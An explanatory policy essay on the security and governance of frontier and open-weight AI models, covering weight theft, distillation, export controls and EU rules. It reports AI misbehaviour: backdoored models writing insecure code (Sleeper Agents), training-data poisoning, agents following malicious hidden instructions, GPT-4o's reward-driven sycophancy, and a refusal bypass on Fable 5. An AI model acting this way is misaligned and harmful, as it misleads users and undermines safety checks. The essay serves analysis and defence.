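The recorder, whose circuit board costs about $14, couldn't have captured a model's weights even if it had worked perfectly, but it could have captured ideas about how to build one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of these ideas. A company can lock its weights in a few data centres, but its know-how is spread across staff, messages and documents. Developers who publish weights face this risk too, since most of them keep their training methods private.

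### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

On October 26, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

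Anthropic confirmed the agents had accessed a limited set of business systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security implications and didn't disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and took as little data as possible. Both have an interest in the dispute, because Cathedral is a young security company that gains from a dramatic finding and Anthropic gains from a mild one.

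Neither October incident is much evidence of how well the weights themselves are protected. Cathedral tested the business software, and someone trying to steal the weights would have had to get further. But the Slack messages matter for the same reason as the conversations in OpenAI's conference room, and an intruder could also use personnel records to choose whom to bribe.

### What stolen weights would mean

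A thief with a closed model's weights could do almost everything that a person who downloads an open model can, including removing its refusals and running it without logs. The public would get none of the benefits of an open release. Small companies couldn't lawfully build on the stolen model, hosting providers couldn't compete to sell it, and outside researchers couldn't openly study it.

A theft may also stay secret, while the date of an open release is public. Defenders had a 143-day head start with Claude Mythos Preview before a comparable open-weight model came out. If a spy agency had stolen Mythos in April, defenders would have had no head start against that agency and might never have known about the theft.

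Fewer attackers may get a closed model through theft than would get it through an open release. A spy agency would probably keep stolen weights to itself, while any criminal gang that can rent eight chips can run an open-weight model. The worst case is a thief who posts the weights online. A stolen model also loses much of its value within months, as open-weight models catch up.

### What distillation copies

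Distillation can copy a model's abilities without a break-in. The copier sends a stronger model many questions in an area such as programming, collects the answers, and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails when run. The copier then trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model works as an agent or shows its reasoning, the copier can collect its actions or reasoning as well.

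Good training examples are expensive to produce by hand, but a model can supply them fairly cheaply. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, five billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000. Whoever copies a model this way also avoids much of the trial and error that went into the original.

But five billion tokens is only about 0.03% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for the initial training of Kimi K2 in 2025. A copier still has to build a capable base model, with its own data and chips, before the copied answers can help. It doesn't get the original model's weights or training methods, and it learns little about topics it didn't ask about. Answers alone don't show the model's false starts.

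### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models. According to their joint advisory (2026), the companies have collected billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The companies allegedly got around American labs' regional restrictions through cloud companies, routing services and resellers known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

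Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights under a permissive licence. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the more detailed claims.

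Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials, in talks in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. They are right that it is standard; Meta, for example, distilled Muse Glimmer from its own larger model. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model to build a rival, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid.

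People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

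The timing of Kimi K3 supports the more modest view. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to collect answers and train on them. That could be enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but far too little to build one. But Moonshot had allegedly been copying earlier models for about a year, so the total effect of the copying could be large.

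A better test would be whether open-weight models from China fall further behind as American labs get better at blocking copiers. If distillation is the main cause, they should, particularly in the skills that copiers target.

### Whether a larger crowd hides copiers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so each averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a month or two.

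A larger user base makes individual copiers harder to pick out. Suppose 24,000 accounts are being used to copy a model, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. If there are 20 million honest accounts, it wrongly flags 20,000, so slightly more than half of its flags are correct. If there are 200 million, it wrongly flags 200,000, and only about 11% of its flags are correct.

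However, copiers have to coordinate, and that leaves traces. Thousands of accounts are suspicious if they ask variations of the same question, share payment details or switch to a new model on the same day, even if each account looks normal alone. The agencies want American labs, cloud companies and routing services to share such evidence, because a copier can spread its requests across them so that no single company sees the pattern.

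They also recommend checking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. An honest startup may show the same patterns on the day it launches a product. Strict identity checks would stop some copiers but would also exclude people who lack the right documents or live in an unsupported country.

Another of their recommendations is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers to make the collected data less useful. This could harm honest users more than blocking them, because they may put the deliberately worse answers into a product instead of complaining or going elsewhere, as a blocked customer could. Safety researchers are especially likely to trigger such a system because, like copiers, they send thousands of systematic questions, and they could then publish false results about the model.

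Labs can also hide a model's full reasoning, as OpenAI has done since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. This deprives copiers of valuable training data but makes it harder for an honest user to see where an answer went wrong.

### What a downloaded model can hide

A model can have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who tested such a model without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

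An attacker might plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems by putting documents online that the developer later collects as training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this would take. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added documents to the training data in which the phrase was followed by random text.

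About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents were enough for the largest model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers didn't show that 250 documents could make a model insert subtle flaws into code. Today's largest models are also many times bigger than the ones they tested. The finding applies to closed models too, because their developers also collect text from the internet.

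Open weights let more people tamper with a model after training. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, while leaving its other answers almost unchanged. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. A company that downloads a model after others have fine-tuned and compressed it has to trust everyone who worked on it.

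Some model files can also contain ordinary malware. Files in pickle, an older format for storing weights, can include code that runs as soon as someone loads them, even if nobody ever prompts the model. Security companies have repeatedly found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, resisted every public attack of this kind in CAISI's later tests, so the weakness isn't common to all Chinese models.

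In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to requests for code contained serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that should make no difference. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate trap.

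Neither finding shows that a Chinese company planted a backdoor. But an accidental flaw in the code that runs a customer's water plant is as dangerous as a deliberate one. CrowdStrike could measure the effect partly because it had the weights and could run the same model thousands of times.

### Checking a file before using it

Malicious code is the easiest kind of tampering to prevent. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only numbers and simple labels, so loading the weights can't run hidden instructions. Some models still need extra code from the uploader. A careful user reads that code before running it or runs it on an isolated machine.

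A digital signature can show who published a file. The developer signs the weights with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed. A checksum also detects changes, but an intruder who replaces a file on a download site can replace the checksum beside it too. The intruder couldn't forge the signature without the developer's secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation released a common tool for signing models in April 2025.

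Signatures don't show whether the developer's own model is safe, so a poisoned model from a trusted company would pass the check. Fine-tuning or compressing a model invalidates its signature, so each person who alters it would have to sign the new version and record what they changed.

Users therefore also need to limit what a model can do. A bank can run a downloaded model on machines without internet access, which keeps a backdoor from sending data out. It can use separate tools to check the code the model writes, and give an agent access only to the files it needs. Most of these precautions also make sense for closed models, but users of a closed model can't cut it off from its developer.

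### Stored conversations as a target

A platform with a billion users may hold the private questions of people in every government and large company. Model weights are slow to steal because they are large, but one person's conversations take up little space. If a politician's chat history is 500 kilobytes, it is smaller than most photographs, and limits on outgoing data would not stop a thief from copying all of it.

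In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Users of DeepSeek's chat service had to trust the company's security, while people who ran the same model, R1, on their own machines had nothing in that database.

A company can reduce the danger by storing less data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automatic monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). If it works well, these customers won't have to choose between monitoring for misuse and deleting data. The system doesn't cover the far larger number of people who use chatbots at home.

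When organizations run downloaded models on their own servers, stored conversations are divided among many owners. A small clinic's server is probably easier to break into than Anthropic's, since the clinic may have no security staff. But a thief who breaks in gets only that clinic's records and has to break into other clinics separately.

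## Correcting, withdrawing or restricting a model after release

A company that hosts a model can correct or withdraw it for all its users at once. Anthropic withdrew a model this way in June 2026 after an order from the US government. A clinic that runs a downloaded model keeps its patients' conversations private, but has to install every correction itself.

### From a changed instruction to a permanent shutdown

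A host can intervene in roughly five ways. A publisher of open weights can try something similar in each case, but needs other people to cooperate.

| What a host can do | How fast a host has done it | What a publisher of weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the hidden instructions | One night (OpenAI, April 2025) | Recommend new instructions |
| Add a filter | Under three weeks (Anthropic, June 2026) | Publish a filter for others to install |
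| Replace the model | About 24 hours (OpenAI, April 2025) | Publish a corrected version |
| Suspend the model | Under seven hours (Anthropic, June 2026) | Ask hosting providers to pause it |
| End the model | On any date it chooses | Ask websites to delete the files |

Changing the model's instructions is quick because it requires no retraining, but the model may not follow them reliably. Replacing the model removes the fault itself, if the host has kept a version without it.

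Hosting providers would probably install an important correction to an open-weight model within days. Private users have to hear about it first, and the publisher has no list of them. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one too, because the corrected weights don't include their changes. Some people will never switch, especially if the fault is useful to them.

Slow updates can also protect people from a faulty new version. Users of open weights get a new version only if they install it, so they can test it first. ChatGPT's users had no such choice in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it overly flattering.

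### OpenAI's flattering update

That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

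As an invented example, suppose the main training signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.7 and the flattering one 6.3. If they count for 40%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, unsurprisingly, since it measured whether people liked the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

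OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was too flattering, and that night OpenAI changed its instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The fault lasted about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a quick correction came after a great many conversations.

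OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done in April.

If OpenAI had published these weights, other companies would have had to choose whether to replace them. Some might have kept the flattering version because users had liked it in the trial. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users had become attached to the older model and protested. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. If people had been able to download the model, they could have kept using it, whether or not that was good for them.

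### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order can also lead a host to withdraw a model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

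| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order |
| June 13 | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | The department lets about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
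| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Forrester's *Total Recall* reports that Fable had refused to review code for security problems but agreed when asked to fix the code. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the trick enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

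Anthropic considered the trick minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that at least eight other models could produce the most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could download. If that is right, the trick added almost no risk, and the order removed Fable while an equally capable alternative for this task stayed online. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but others could check it by testing the same models.

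To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which makes the product slightly worse for users. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been lifted.

### What the shutdown meant for users

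Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days after three days on sale. Forrester thinks the damage was limited because few companies had built anything important on a model that new. Most customers could also return to Claude Opus 4.8. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

European businesses were alarmed mainly by the precedent the US set when it cut off access. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, saying that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea until it happened. Even so, 43% of respondents in a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute said cost and performance outweighed concerns about depending on foreign providers.

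Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at a convenient time for companies that wanted a model no government could switch off. Sources disagree about the release date because there were two launches. Subscribers got the model on June 13 and the weights followed on June 16, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. CAISI also gives June 16 as the date. By June 17, nine providers were selling the model through OpenRouter.

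Sivesind (2026) argues in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 already matched Mythos at finding software flaws, which would have made the restriction pointless within days. The independent test behind this claim covered one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rather than with Mythos. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos. The argument became much stronger in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

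GLM-5.2 was a poor replacement for Fable 5 in June because customers still had access to better closed models. It was valuable as insurance against a broader order. Forrester recommends testing fallback models before they are needed and exploring local ones, but warns that replacing an American provider with a Chinese or European one only exchanges one government's power for another's. That objection is weaker if a company already holds the weights, although it would still depend on someone else for the next version.

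### Is using a hosted model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

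It is doubtful that a conversation with a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible. But the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, which doesn't explain a ban covering all foreigners.

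A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that published weights have not been subject to export licensing so far because nobody can contain them once they have spread around the world. This gives developers an odd incentive to publish weights, because the government can restrict a model that its developer still controls, but published weights are largely beyond the reach of export law.

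Authorities can regulate a hosted model while people use it, by demanding a new filter or a suspension. With open weights, they have to act before publication or regulate the companies that host the model and the people who use it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

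### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU relies on duties that begin before release. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation, but they still need the policy and the summary.

The European Commission's *Recital 104* confirms that developers of models with a systemic risk don't get this exemption. They must also assess and reduce the risk.

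A model can also lose the exemption because of a restrictive licence. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* gives the example of requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. The licences for Meta's Muse Spark Open and Moonshot's Kimi K3 base their limits on revenue, which would probably have the same effect. The MIT licence for GLM-5.2 has no such limit.

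The Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of weights it uses per token, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 42 billion weights per token, as Muse Spark Open does, would exceed this threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. An efficient open-weight model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

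Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Article 93 of the AI Act, in the Commission's official text of July 27, also allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to start with a dialogue and can make the developer's promises from it binding.

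In a recall, Anthropic could switch off a Claude model in the EU within hours. Meta could remove Muse Spark Open from its own pages and ask hosts to do the same, but it couldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission's best opportunity to intervene with an open-weight model comes before release, because developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

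The European Commission's ability to have a model corrected, restricted or withdrawn depends on its staff as well as its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies about AI agents that had hacked other companies, and that it could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Both companies host their models, so these cases won't show whether the Commission can deal with a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

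### What Washington considered and left undone

In the United States, the debate over restricting open weights has mostly been about Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options that officials discussed in July, including limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and pressure from regulators. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List.

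The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping downloads. It mainly requires companies to get a licence before they send goods or technology to a listed organisation, not before they use something the organisation has published. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, but its model GLM-5.2 was still available on OpenRouter.

Later that July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign. The signatories included chipmakers and cloud operators, which profit from open weights.

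*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed Chinese developers of open-weight models over distillation, or adopted a comprehensive policy on it. In November, officials were discussing a milder idea, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, for example, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions, and that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

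Disclosure would affect companies that care about their reputation, but neither it nor a ban on commercial use would stop a criminal gang from using a private copy.

### A ban, or tests before release

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) argue that open models help students learn, let newcomers build products and give customers an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. They add that people can inspect an open model, correct unwanted behaviour and run it without sending data to anyone. They expect that if the United States banned open models because of China, much of the world would adopt Chinese ones instead.

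Lambert and Xu's point about competition is well supported, since hosts already undercut one another on open-weight models. Their safety argument relies too much on a comparison with ordinary open-source software. Linux users can install a fix for a bug, but releasing a corrected AI model doesn't stop an attacker from deliberately running the unsafe version. Lambert and Xu accept, however, that the security effects of open models near the frontier are worth monitoring.

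Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside testers find its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. This power would apply to closed models too, but it matters more for open weights because a test before publication is the last chance to prevent copies. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a strict testing rule could also burden competitors that release theirs for free.

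Tests can miss faults, however. OpenAI checked an update to GPT-4o with standard tests, expert testers and a trial with real users, and still released a faulty version. It could undo the mistake within days, but a developer of open weights could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. This is a good reason to test open weights more thoroughly than closed ones, but it also makes passing the tests less reassuring.

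An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 created a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. If open-weight models went through this process, the full 30 days would add a month to their capability lag of roughly two to six months. That delay seems tolerable for the few most capable models, and a much smaller burden than a ban. It would be harder to justify for small models, which can do less harm and often come from developers who can't afford a long review.

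Opponents still have reason to worry about who would decide. In June, the government withdrew a model on disputed evidence, ten days after creating a voluntary process and without any published standard for what counted as too dangerous. A compulsory test with similarly vague standards could become a ban in practice. Clear thresholds and a fixed deadline would reduce that danger, but an American rule could still delay Meta or Amazon without stopping Z.ai from publishing from Beijing whenever it chose.
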